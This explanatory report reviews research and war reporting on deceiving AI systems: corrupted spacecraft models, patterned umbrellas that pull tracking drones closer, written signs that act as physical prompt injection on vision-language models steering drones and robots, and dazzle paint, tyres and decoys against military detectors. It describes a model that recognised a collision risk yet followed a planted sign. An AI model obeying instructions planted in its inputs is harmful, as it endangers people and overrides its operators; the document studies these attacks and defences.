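Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, assumed that an attacker had this kind of access. In a simulation based on NASA's open-source flight software, they ran two attacks using malware already on the spacecraft.

The first attack targeted a model that predicts changes in a spacecraft's speed during landing. The team had trained it on data from a flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. The malware retrained the model with a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how much the model changes in each training step. The steps became so large that the model overshot every good solution, and its predictions became useless. This is sabotage more than deception, because the attacker changes the model itself.

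In the second attack, malware added random noise to video of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars before the images reached a crater detector, which then failed to find the craters. The detector was a stand-in for the rover's own navigation system, so the result doesn't show that the real landing was vulnerable.

Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can command a spacecraft has little reason to use subtle tricks against its AI. Attacks that alter the scene in front of the camera are more worrying because they need no access to the spacecraft. The researchers give the example that someone might alter the visual markings on a ship where a rocket lands, but they did not test this.

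Threat taxonomies, which are catalogues of possible attacks that help engineers decide what to protect against, contain many such untested ideas. Thummala and colleagues criticise a leading taxonomy, the Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA, for mentioning data poisoning only briefly and neglecting false visual input. Their own list includes draining a satellite's battery by forcing its AI to do needless calculations, and passing a corrupted model from one satellite to others that train together.

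Peled and colleagues' taxonomy covers both false sensor inputs and corrupted onboard retraining. They call these threats prospective and know of no confirmed satellite incident caused by an attack on machine learning. The taxonomy also includes jamming and hijacked broadcasts, which have occurred for decades, so readers can infer little about an attack's likelihood from its inclusion.

### Identifying satellites from the ground

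Observers on the ground identify a satellite mainly by its orbit. Radars and telescopes measure where an object is, and software compares the measurements with the predicted positions of all catalogued objects. If one prediction is close enough, the software assigns the measurements to that catalogued object.

A small manoeuvre can break this match. If a satellite in a nearly circular orbit changes its speed slightly along its direction of travel, its distance from the predicted position grows with each orbit by about

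3 × change in speed × time per orbit

If a satellite with a 95-minute orbit changes its speed by 0.1 metres per second, it drifts from its predicted position by about 1.7 kilometres per orbit, or about 26 kilometres a day. Tracking software that searches within 10 kilometres of the predicted position loses the satellite after about nine hours. The satellite may then appear to be a new, unknown object. Observers can often identify it by calculating the old and new orbits backwards to the point where they meet, which is where the manoeuvre took place. This is harder if the satellite manoeuvres repeatedly or flies close to others, because the software may then swap their identities.

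False data can cause similar confusion. An operator could announce a false orbit, or an intruder could alter the catalogue. An entry can also be wrong simply because it is old. The researchers who traced GPS interference to a Russian satellite had to allow for errors in orbital data that was 40 hours old. Independent measurements are the best protection against false entries, since anyone with a suitable telescope can check whether the satellite is at its catalogued position.

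Brightness gives observers a second clue. Most satellites are too far away to show any shape in an ordinary telescope, but their brightness depends on their size, surface and angle to the sun. For the same shape and angles,

brightness ∝ reflectivity × area ÷ distance²

A surface of 1 square metre that reflects 80% of the light looks as bright as one of 4 square metres that reflects 20%. Changes in brightness over time also give clues to how an object is rotating. A tumbling object may flash at regular intervals, while one that holds its orientation usually brightens and fades smoothly. An operator can alter this pattern by turning the satellite or its solar panels, but the panels may then produce less power.

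Radar echoes give a third clue to a satellite's identity, because their strength depends on its size, shape and material. Some radars can also combine echoes from different angles into an image. Metal reflectors could add bright points to that image. In simulated attacks, similar reflectors misled a network that recognizes ground vehicles by radar.

Neural networks can learn to classify satellites from brightness patterns or radar images, so they may share the weaknesses of other image classifiers. Peled and colleagues' taxonomy has an entry for camouflage, concealment and decoys that hide a spacecraft's position, appearance or activity, but the entry includes no example of anyone fooling an AI system this way.

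A decoy would also have to move like the satellite it imitates. In low orbit, thin air slows every object, and the deceleration is proportional to

area ÷ mass

A balloon with the same size and shape as a satellite but a hundredth of its mass slows down 100 times as quickly. Even if it fooled a network that used only brightness data, ordinary tracking would soon show that it was too light.

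## Can a drone's AI be misled while it tracks a target or reads a scene?

Researchers have used a patterned umbrella to draw consumer drones closer to the person they were following, and have used printed signs to make AI models choose the wrong action for a robot. The studies used consumer drones, ground robots, photographs and simulators, and none tested a military drone.

### How a tracking drone keeps its distance

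Many drones can follow a chosen person or vehicle. The operator marks the target once, and a neural network called a tracker then searches for it in every new frame. The tracker outputs several possible boxes, each with a confidence score, and the flight controller keeps the highest-scoring box in the centre of the picture.

A single ordinary camera doesn't measure distance, so the controller relies on the size of the box, which halves in height when the distance doubles. If the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone flies forward until the box is back to its original height. This works as long as the box encloses the whole person. If the tracker instead boxes a small part of something the person is holding, the drone flies closer until

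new distance = original distance × height of the boxed part ÷ height of the person

Suppose a drone follows a person 1.7 metres tall from 12 metres away, and its tracker locks onto an area 34 centimetres tall. The drone approaches to 2.4 metres. The area would have to be only 7 centimetres tall to bring the drone within half a metre.

### An umbrella that pulls drones in

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The person being followed opens an umbrella printed with a pattern and points it at the drone. A program designed each pattern against a particular tracker, much as other programs design patches for car roofs, but here the goal is to make the tracker report a small box inside the umbrella. The tracker must also report the box with high confidence, because a drone that loses its target may stop following.

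With an ordinary pattern, the tracker locks onto one fixed area, so the drone comes closer and then stops. The team also designed "progressive" patterns. Their program simulated the drone's approach and optimised the pattern for each distance. As the drone comes nearer, its camera records finer detail and the tracker's box shrinks to a smaller and smaller part of the pattern. The box never returns to its original size, so the drone keeps coming.

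The team tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, using four trackers whose inner workings they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the tracking box had regained its original size. The test was a closed loop because each step changed the next image, but it left out speed, braking and wind.

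| Pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive, against two trackers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary, against four trackers | 100% | 86–100% | 0% |

A net gun has a range of 9 metres, and the light attack on stereo cameras has a range of 6 metres. At half a metre, the person can hit the drone with the umbrella. The last column is the most informative. If the seven starting points were a metre apart, four of them were already within net range. The person and the place were also the same as in the videos used to design the patterns.

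Xie and colleagues then made ten flights with each of three consumer drones whose software they had not seen. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never within half a metre. The much lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 follow people from only about 2 metres away. The Neo came within half a metre in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. The team suspects that these two lack a check on the tracker's output that the Mini has. In a separate demonstration, they lured the Mini closer and caught it with a net gun.

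With only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. But the pattern clearly had an effect, because none of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the consumer drones. It had an ordinary pattern, in which the program had generated a shape like a standing person. Progressive patterns had done best on known trackers but did worse than ordinary ones on unknown trackers. In software tests, the team averaged each pattern's success rates under strict and lenient definitions of success. On trackers they were not designed for, ordinary patterns scored 13.1% on average and progressive ones 4.0%. An attacker who doesn't know the drone's software may therefore have to settle for a pattern that draws the drone only part of the way.

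An attacker can also print a photograph of the person on the umbrella, which is simpler and requires no knowledge of the tracker. When the team knew the person and the place in advance, photographs scored 36.0% in software, compared with 53.6% for progressive patterns. With an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place, the scores fell to 12.6% for photographs and 34.0% for progressive patterns. Optimising the pattern therefore helped most when the attacker could not prepare for the exact scene.

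The umbrellas worked well up to 20 metres away in phone videos, and some showed an effect at 30 or 40 metres. Consumer drones usually follow people from no more than 20 metres. In simulation, the effect changed little as long as the umbrella pointed within about 10 degrees of the camera, but it was much weaker at 30 degrees.

### Checks that look for odd behaviour

Some defences look for bounding boxes that change in implausible ways. PercepGuard, designed for self-driving cars, checks whether a box's shape and movement over ten frames fit a pedestrian. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases when the patterns were not designed to evade such checks. When Xie and colleagues redesigned the patterns so that the false box kept human proportions, the alarm rate fell to 2.8%.

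Another defence, VOGUES, compares the tracker's output with the outputs of a separate object detector and a program that estimates body posture. A similar redesign of the patterns cut its alarm rate from 88.8% to 52.4%. VOGUES also raised false alarms for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. The team ran these tests in software and did not try the redesigned patterns on the consumer drones.

Measuring the distance directly would be a more promising check. The umbrella changes the size of the box the tracker draws around the target, but not the time a laser pulse takes to reach the target and return. A drone with a laser rangefinder could detect that the box had halved in size while the distance had stayed the same.

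### How a sign can become an instruction

Plain words can mislead vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Developers have begun to use these models to plan robots' actions. For example, an operator might ask for a safe landing place. The model identifies a roof in the camera image, and ordinary control software flies the drone there.

The model converts the operator's words and the image into the same kind of internal numbers and processes them together in its language part. It has also learned to read text in images, which it needs for road signs and labels. Nothing in this basic design reliably distinguishes the operator's orders from words in the scene. Developers can train a model to give the operator priority, but this may not always work. Putting an instruction where a model will read it as part of its data is called indirect prompt injection.

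Text in a scene can mislead an AI model that reads it by stating something false, such as that a roof is clear, or by giving a command. People also fall for false statements, so only the weakness to commands is specific to these models.

### False signs for drones and robots

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched systematically for signs that work. A language model generated short phrases, and a program tested them on the target model and fed the results back. A second program then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours. The attack was black-box, but the attacker could query the model and knew its task and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

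| Task | Images | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a particular police car from the air | Simulated | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Choose a safe roof to land on | Simulated | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Decide whether a ground robot should drive on | Real camera | 87.8–92.5% | 42.1–54.3% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for the first task, but the highest rate in its results table is 92.5%. InternVL also gave the attacker's preferred answer in 14.5% to 17.4% of cases where no sign was present, so the signs account for somewhat less of the success rate than the table suggests.

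The first task comes from CloudTrack, a system that helps drones find and follow an object from a description. A detector picks out all the cars, and the vision-language model decides which one matches. Burbano and colleagues put lettering on a civilian car that identified it as the police car. The lettering was a false statement, not a command, and a human observer might believe it too. They tested only whether the model picked the wrong car in separate images, not whether a drone then followed it.

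In the landing task, the drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one with a sign marking it as safe for landing. The team also ran a closed-loop simulation with a clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

For the test with the real robot, the team parked a second vehicle in front of it and placed a printed sign on or beside that vehicle. They then gave photographs from the robot's camera to GPT-4o, and an attack counted as successful if the model produced a wrong command, without an actual collision. One of its answers stated that the robot could hit something if it moved forward, but still recommended moving forward because of the sign. A better camera would not have helped, because the model had already recognised the danger.

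The wording of the sign mattered most, but colour also made a large difference. On the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen phrases in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimised colours raised this to 72.8%. A poorly chosen phrase succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even with optimised colours. Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which could make them less obvious to bystanders.

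Signs designed for one exact view succeeded 84% of the time on that view but only 48% on new images, while signs designed for many views at once succeeded 71% of the time on new images. An attacker who can't predict the drone's approach is therefore better off with a sign designed for many views.

Meaningless patterns misled the AI less often than words did. For the landing task, the team optimised an adversarial patch against a different model, LLaVA. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. The change of model may explain part of the difference between patterns and words.

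*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) repeated the rooftop attack and tried a defence that compares the text with what is visible around it. Because there were people on the roof, the defence classified the sign as misleading and chose the other roof. This method suits false statements about things the camera can see, but it would help less with lettering on a car, where there might be nothing else in the picture to contradict the words.

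### Attacks without knowledge of the task

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed a much less informed attacker, who knows only the system's name. In a small experiment, they gave four models the same name and showed them written commands. All four followed a command addressed to that name and ignored one addressed to a different name. The attack therefore addresses the system by name, and a program selects the wording that a model can read most reliably.

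The team tested ten models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama families, all older than today's. In simulated streets and homes, the attack usually succeeded in more than 70% of cases, and often in more than 90%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, at 16% to 35%. The team counted an attack as successful if the answer contained a word the sign was meant to elicit, such as "stop", which is easier to achieve than sending a vehicle to a place of the attacker's choice.

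On a real ground vehicle, success rates ranged from 80% to 98% across six models, but they depended heavily on distance and angle:

| Position of the sign | Lowest and highest success rate across six models |
|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 81–99% |
| 3 metres away | 50–89% |
| 5 metres away | 5–36% |
| Seen from 60 degrees to the side | 3–31% |

The sign has to be large enough in the picture for the model to read it. In simulation, most attacks worked when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the image. At 5% the results varied widely, and at 3% no model exceeded 38%. For a drone, these are demanding sizes. A camera 100 metres up with a 60-degree field of view covers a square about 115 metres across, and 5% of that is

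0.05 × 115² ≈ 660 square metres

or a sign about 26 metres wide. A sharper camera, or software that enlarges parts of the image before the model sees them, could make a much smaller sign readable. A drone that is landing also comes closer by itself, which makes landing an easier task to attack than searching from high altitude.

### Do newer models resist?

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) ran 5,670 trials with simple printed notes made without computer optimisation. Each model was given a photograph of a table and had to tell a robot arm which fruit to put in which basket. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. On GPT-4o and Gemini, notes worded to carry the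 authority of an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials.

The paper attributes Qwen's low rate to a lack of attention to text, and states that Qwen always complied when it mentioned the note. The paper's figures contradict the second claim, because they imply that Qwen complied about 90 times and explicitly rejected the note about 345 times. It didn't mention the note in the remaining 1,365 or so trials, so inattention probably explains much of its resistance, but not all of it. By the same calculation, GPT-4o complied in about 77% of the trials in which it mentioned the note, and Qwen in about 21%.

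Two other studies from 2026 included more recent models. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) placed boards and notes with written instructions in virtual and real rooms and streets to try to make models describe the scene wrongly. In one set of tests, GPT-5 helped choose where to put the text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated the result. Li and Chen report that the attack worked on several models and that none of the defences they tried was reliable.

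*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with images meant for software agents that read screenshots and documents. The attack made the models issue a harmful command in at least 47% of cases. This rate isn't directly comparable to GPT-4o's 27%, because the images were digital and the attack adapted to each model's answers. But it does show that the problem was still unsolved in mid-2026.

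Being able to read text can make a model more vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues believe their signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL in new images because GPT-4o reads text better. Ling and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been resistant because it reads text poorly. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising that a sign has no authority. The studies used different tasks and attacks, so we can't tell from them which effect is stronger.

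Even the effect of tilting the text is uncertain. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that rotation halved the success rate on a Mistral model but did not change it on GPT-4o. In one of Ling and colleagues' simulators, however, a 45-degree rotation cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 92% to 43%.

Simple defences worked well against the notes on the table. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack's success rate by 75% to 100%, depending on the model. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query cut it by 85% to 100%, and covering all text before the model saw the image stopped every attack. But Samarakoon and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defences. Covering text also removes useful signs, and when Ling and colleagues masked only suspicious keywords, more attacks got through. Losing the text may matter little to a drone that only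 has to find a flat place to land, but a drone that has to read vehicle markings needs it.

### Patterns and words compared

| | Patterned umbrella | Written sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable software | Trackers that follow a box | Models that read text and choose actions |
| What the attacker needs | The tracker's inner workings, or luck with an unknown one | In *CHAI*, the task, the system prompt and the ability to query the model; in Ling and colleagues' study, only a name |
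| Best physical evidence | Consumer drones in flight | Ground robots at short range |
| Who might notice | An operator watching the box shrink | Anyone who can read the sign |
| Effect of a more capable model | Unclear | Better reading increases exposure, better judgement may reduce it |

Bystanders are unlikely to see the umbrella as an attack. Xie and colleagues showed 200 people a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd on a day without rain, and 116 didn't notice the umbrella. When asked to pick the most suspicious of nine umbrellas, only 10 chose the one with the adversarial pattern. Others could have found it suspicious but picked a different one, so this probably understates how many would be wary of it. The drone's operator has better clues than a passer-by. On the DJI remote control, the tracking box visibly shrank to a small part of the umbrella while the drone sped forward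 and down.

A written sign is easier to recognise, but an attacker can use another language or show the text only briefly on a screen. If a drone flies without a radio link, no operator sees its video, so neither attack has to look innocent.

More capable trackers may not be safer. MixFormer, the most advanced of the four trackers Xie and colleagues tested, was the easiest to fool with a progressive pattern in software, at 78.7% compared with 36% to 51% for the others, though one model is not enough to establish a trend. A tracker that only outputs boxes at least cannot be misled by written commands.

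### From consumer drones to military ones

The umbrella results apply most directly when a soldier uses the same consumer drone with the same tracking software. Even a software update could change the outcome, and the differences between that drone and purpose-built military drones matter more than an update.

Many strike drones are meant to hit their target, so drawing them closer achieves nothing. The false box also stays inside the umbrella, so a drone steering towards the centre of the box would still dive at the person holding the umbrella. To protect that person, a pattern would have to move the box away or make the tracker lose the target, which is a different attack. Drawing a drone closer makes more sense against surveillance drones that keep their distance.

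Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a 65-times zoom camera that can read a number plate from about 250 metres and follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres. Zoom can make a distant pattern large enough to work, so range alone doesn't protect the drone. But the false box shortens the distance proportionally. If it makes the target look five times smaller, a drone 1,000 metres away would approach to 200 metres, still far beyond the reach of a net gun. The drone might also zoom in to restore the size of the box, without moving.

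Either attack has less time to work on a faster drone. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the umbrella's proven range of 20 metres in two thirds of a second, so the pattern would appear in only about 13 frames for a tracker that processes 20 frames a second. A sign readable only from a few metres away could be read for even less time.

Other sensors could make the attacks harder or expose them. A thermal camera records heat, so it would show little of a pattern or text in ordinary ink, although the umbrella could still hide the person behind it. A laser rangefinder would reveal the false distance. These sensors help only if the software compares their readings with the camera image, and a small, cheap drone may not carry them.

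The software is the largest unknown. Most of the umbrellas failed even on consumer drones that anyone can buy and test, and a military tracker is harder to obtain, although captured wreckage might provide one. Written commands are a threat only if a vision-language model influences what the drone does. The Hornet strike drone finds its targets with an object detector, which labels objects and has no instructions that a sign could override. If developers add a vision-language model to choose targets or landing places, they will also add this weakness. Burbano and colleagues point out that training a model for a special task, as a military developer might, doesn't by itself remove the weakness.

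## What has deception of AI-guided drones achieved in war?

No public evidence shows that disguising a target from a drone's AI has saved any truck or aircraft in the war in Ukraine. Russia has tried it with painted stripes and old tyres, but the public record consists mostly of photographs and expert opinion. Unarmed decoy drones have a better record, although they deceive air defence radar rather than image recognition.

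### Zebra stripes on supply trucks

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of military trucks painted with black and white stripes. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on KAMAZ and Ural trucks, one of fairly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels. According to a Russian report, *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (www1.ru, 2026), the paint is meant to counter the cameras of the Hornet, the American-made strike drone that Ukraine flies against Russian supply routes. It is unclear how many trucks Russia has painted.

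The Hornet is cheap enough for Ukraine to send after single trucks. Price estimates range from about $4,600, in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, to $6,000, in RFE/RL's reporting. The drone depends mainly on visible light. Shumlianskyi describes two daytime cameras, though Russian sources began reporting an experimental thermal camera in early spring 2026.

The stripes resemble the "dazzle" camouflage that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The stripes on a truck are meant to keep software from recognising the vehicle at all.

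### Why unfamiliar paint can confuse a detector

If a detector's training images show only green trucks, a striped truck is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the data. In comments to RFE/RL, Todd Humphreys used that term for the painted trucks, and he thinks the tactic may work better than many people realise.

Suppose a detector gives a green truck a raw score of 3, or a confidence of 0.95. If the paint removes cues that contributed 4 points, the score falls to −1 and the confidence to 0.27, and software with a threshold of 0.5 discards the detection. If those cues contributed only 2 points, the confidence would be 0.73 and the drone would still detect the truck. Humphreys' explanation is a good reason to expect a lower score, but how much lower depends on what the network has learned. The paint may hardly change the score if the network relies on the shape of the cab and the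 shadow under the chassis.

The camera also has to be close enough to resolve the stripes. With the lens assumed earlier for the printed car roofs, each pixel covers 15 centimetres at a distance of 300 metres and 25 centimetres at 500. A 40-centimetre stripe therefore spans nearly three pixels at 300 metres and fewer than two at 500. At a kilometre the stripe is narrower than a pixel, so black and white blend and the truck appears grey to the detector.

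Stripes are much easier to produce than an optimised adversarial patch, because painting them requires no knowledge of the detector. A patch designer needs the model itself or a good substitute. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, Russia captured a Hornet without the software that makes it work. Russia therefore can't easily design a patch for the Hornet, and it can't check in a laboratory whether the stripes work.

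A pattern can work without being optimised, as random patterns on car roofs did in Woo and Lee's software tests. But those patterns were digital and seen from above, so the result doesn't apply to a muddy truck seen at an angle.

### How long can the paint work?

Humphreys expects any particular paint pattern to work only briefly, because developers would retrain the detector on thousands of images of striped vehicles. Russia could then change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. The swirling pattern may already be such a change, since RFE/RL reports that it appeared after the zebra stripes.

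Newdick points out that developers can train detection software quickly in a digital environment. They could add artificial stripes to the truck images they already have, so they may not need thousands of photographs of real striped trucks. If they used many different patterns, the network might learn to rely less on paint in general, which would make Russia's next pattern less effective. Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to prepare a detector for endless different patterns.

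A striped truck could even become an easier target than a plain one. Civilian trucks share the same roads, and Newdick notes that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana, Branka Marijan of the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares warns that a detector trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

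Dazzle paint does little against thermal cameras, because ordinary paint hides little of the heat from the engine, tyres and bodywork. In sunshine the black stripes may become warmer than the white ones and show up faintly, but the hot engine remains visible. Marijan expects the paint to offer very little protection if the drone finds targets mainly by heat. It could be more useful against Hornets with only daytime cameras, which rely on the visible appearance that the paint changes.

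### What a human operator changes

People easily recognise a striped truck and probably notice it sooner than a green one. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, expects the paint to have little effect on a drone operator, except perhaps a psychological one. People still fly most combat drones remotely, according to an Economist article republished by Infobae.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If the detector and the operator notice trucks independently of each other, then

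chance of finding the truck = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − h)

where a is the chance that the detector marks it and h the chance that the operator spots it unaided. Suppose the paint cuts a from 90% to 40%. For an operator who watches a single drone's video, suppose h is 50% for a plain truck and 80% for a striped one. For an operator who supervises several drones at once, suppose it is 10% and 20%. These are invented figures, but they give:

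| Who is watching | Plain truck found | Striped truck found |
|---|---|---|
| An operator with one drone | 95% | 88% |
| An operator with several drones | 91% | 52% |
| Nobody | 90% | 40% |

The paint is almost useless in the first case but valuable in the last. Newdick similarly argues that such paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see it, even through a sensor.

Ukrainian accounts of the operator's role differ slightly. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's military technology initiative, told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that the software can recognise and attack a target without the operator. The officer added that a person "usually" makes the decision, and that the unit's policy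 is that only the operator should. Either way, the units follow a rule of human authorisation that the technology doesn't enforce.

Authorisation lets a person reject something the detector has wrongly marked, such as a decoy or a school bus. But it doesn't defeat the stripes on its own, because a truck the detector has missed never comes up for approval, so someone has to watch the video as well as the prompts.

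Crews seem to watch the AI as it guides the drone. In Radio Svoboda's *Україна змінює правила війни. Росія шукає захист від middle strike*, a Ukrainian crew member with the call sign Riki says the AI doesn't always manage its approach when the wind gusts or the drone's height changes. The navigator's job is to monitor the process and, if the AI fails, take control and hit the target. This would work just as well if paint caused the failure, as long as the video link still worked, so jamming the link could make the paint more useful.

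The operator has little time to correct a mistake during the final dive. Shumlianskyi gives a diving speed of up to 200 kilometres per hour, at which a Hornet covers the last 300 to 500 metres in about five to nine seconds. But the paint probably matters less by then, because once the drone has locked on, its software only has to follow the marked object from frame to frame, whether or not it recognises the object as a truck. Strong contrasts may make that easier.

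### Did the stripes protect any trucks?

Ukrainian drones hit more vehicles in the months after the paint appeared. The French analyst Clément Molin counts hits in videos that the Ukrainian side publishes, using only those filmed more than 20 kilometres behind the front. He counted 586 trucks in July, according to Charter97's *Дроны Украины методично крушат военную логистику РФ* (2026). Axe's *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare* (2026) reports 630 for August and 770 for September, the highest of any month in 2026 up to then.

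The paint didn't stop the campaign, but it isn't possible to tell from these totals whether it helped the trucks that had it. Molin counts all vehicles together, and the total also depends on how many drones Ukraine launched and how many trucks were on the road. The videos are also a biased sample that leaves out the paint's successes, because there is no hit to publish when a drone flies past a striped truck without recognising it.

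For a fair test, we would need to compare

striped trucks hit ÷ striped trucks that used the road

with the same ratio for plain trucks on the same road in the same weeks. Nobody has published either ratio. There is only a rough figure for all traffic. Events in Ukraine (2026) relays an estimate by Molin that drones hit at most 1–5% of the vehicles on key roads.

With a rate that low, a photograph of a striped truck that has survived proves almost nothing. If drones hit 2% of plain trucks and the paint has no effect at all, the chance that 50 striped trucks all get through is

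0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about one in three. Even if plain trucks faced a 5% risk and the paint halved it, an analyst would need to follow roughly 900 trucks of each kind to have a good chance (80%) of detecting the difference.

Russia also introduced other defences at the same time. Trucks on the road to Crimea now mostly travel in groups of three to five, with two or three air defence vehicles, according to Charter97's *ВСУ методично крушат логистику РФ на юге* (2026). The Azov officer described nets and people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. Rubicon, a Russian drone formation, claims to have shot down 1,800 drones in September, though Molin advises caution because Russian forces often exaggerate. These other defences would make it hard to tell how much of any drop in the hit rate was due to paint.

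The remaining evidence is opinion, and neither side has claimed that the stripes achieve much. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised them thought they were unlikely to affect modern AI, but added that they could only be judged in combat. The Azov officer said in June that no Russian countermeasure was effective yet, but the stripes had then been publicly known for less than two weeks, and a Ukrainian officer has good reason to play them down. Brave1 said that Ukraine was adapting to new camouflage but declined to give specifics.

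### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar on aircraft in 2023, when satellite images showed Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car or truck tyres on their wings and fuselages. Some observers thought the tyres were physical protection against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures. Ukraine was receiving missiles with infrared cameras at about that time.

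Tyres suit that purpose better than paint. They change the aircraft's outline and can break up its heat pattern, because rubber warms and cools differently from a metal wing. But they don't help against a weapon that flies to stored coordinates if the aircraft is still parked there.

The main official evidence is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, in September 2024. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone presents this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but in the quoted remarks she describes only the effect on computer vision and doesn't mention Russian plans, a particular missile or a failed attack. Her remark makes it plausible that the tyres can work, but it doesn't show that they have protected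 a bomber.

Independent evidence is no stronger. In 2023, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* called the tyres' effectiveness unknown. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, written after Ukraine's large drone attack on Russian bombers in 2025, still calls their effectiveness "anyone's guess".

Moore's main concern was the speed of retraining. If it takes six months to teach a model to recognise aircraft with tyres, she argued, the other side can put something else on top the next day. As a rough model,

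share of time that a disguise works = R ÷ (R + P)

where R is the time needed to retrain the model and load it onto the weapons, and P is the time the other side then needs to change the disguise. With 180 days for R and one day for P, the share is 99%. If retraining takes a week and a new disguise four weeks, it is only 20%. This assumes that every new disguise works until the next update. The race probably favours the bombers' owner more than the trucks', because a crew can rearrange tyres on a few aircraft much faster than an army can repaint its trucks.

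Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground at its air bases. RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* reports that Justin Bronk, an airpower expert at the British think tank, thinks they are likely meant to attract attack drones with simple image recognition. A flat outline casts no shadow and has no warm engines, so a drone with better sensors could reject it. In August 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in a discussion of inflatable F-35s that a decoy has to imitate an aircraft's signature and its daily pattern of activity to deceive advanced algorithms.

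### Decoy drones and the price of shooting them down

Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoy drones along with its armed Shahed and Geran drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and sends them back towards the radar. The echo resembles an armed drone's closely enough that defenders treat the decoy as a threat. According to media accounts that Maurin cites, decoys have made up half of some swarms.

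Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. The cost ratio is

interceptor price × interceptors fired per decoy ÷ decoy price

A defender who fires one $500,000 missile at each $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker. With a $3 million missile, the defender spends 300 times as much.

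Decoys work because firing at an unidentified drone can still be the right decision. If half the drones are armed and an armed one would cause $10 million of damage, letting an unidentified drone through costs $5 million on average, ten times the price of the cheaper missile.

Running out of missiles may be worse than the expense. For example, a battery with 60 missiles that never miss could destroy all 50 drones in an armed attack. If 50 decoys joined them and the crew couldn't tell the difference, the missiles would destroy about 30 armed drones on average, and 20 would get through.

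Cheap interceptors reverse the cost advantage of decoys. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so the defender can use up to four against a $10,000 decoy, or two against a $5,000 one, without spending more than the attacker. Ukraine has also built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

Interceptor drones that recognise targets by camera may bring image deception into this contest too. Infobae reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle paint too, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptors to identify. As with the trucks, it is uncertain whether the paint works.

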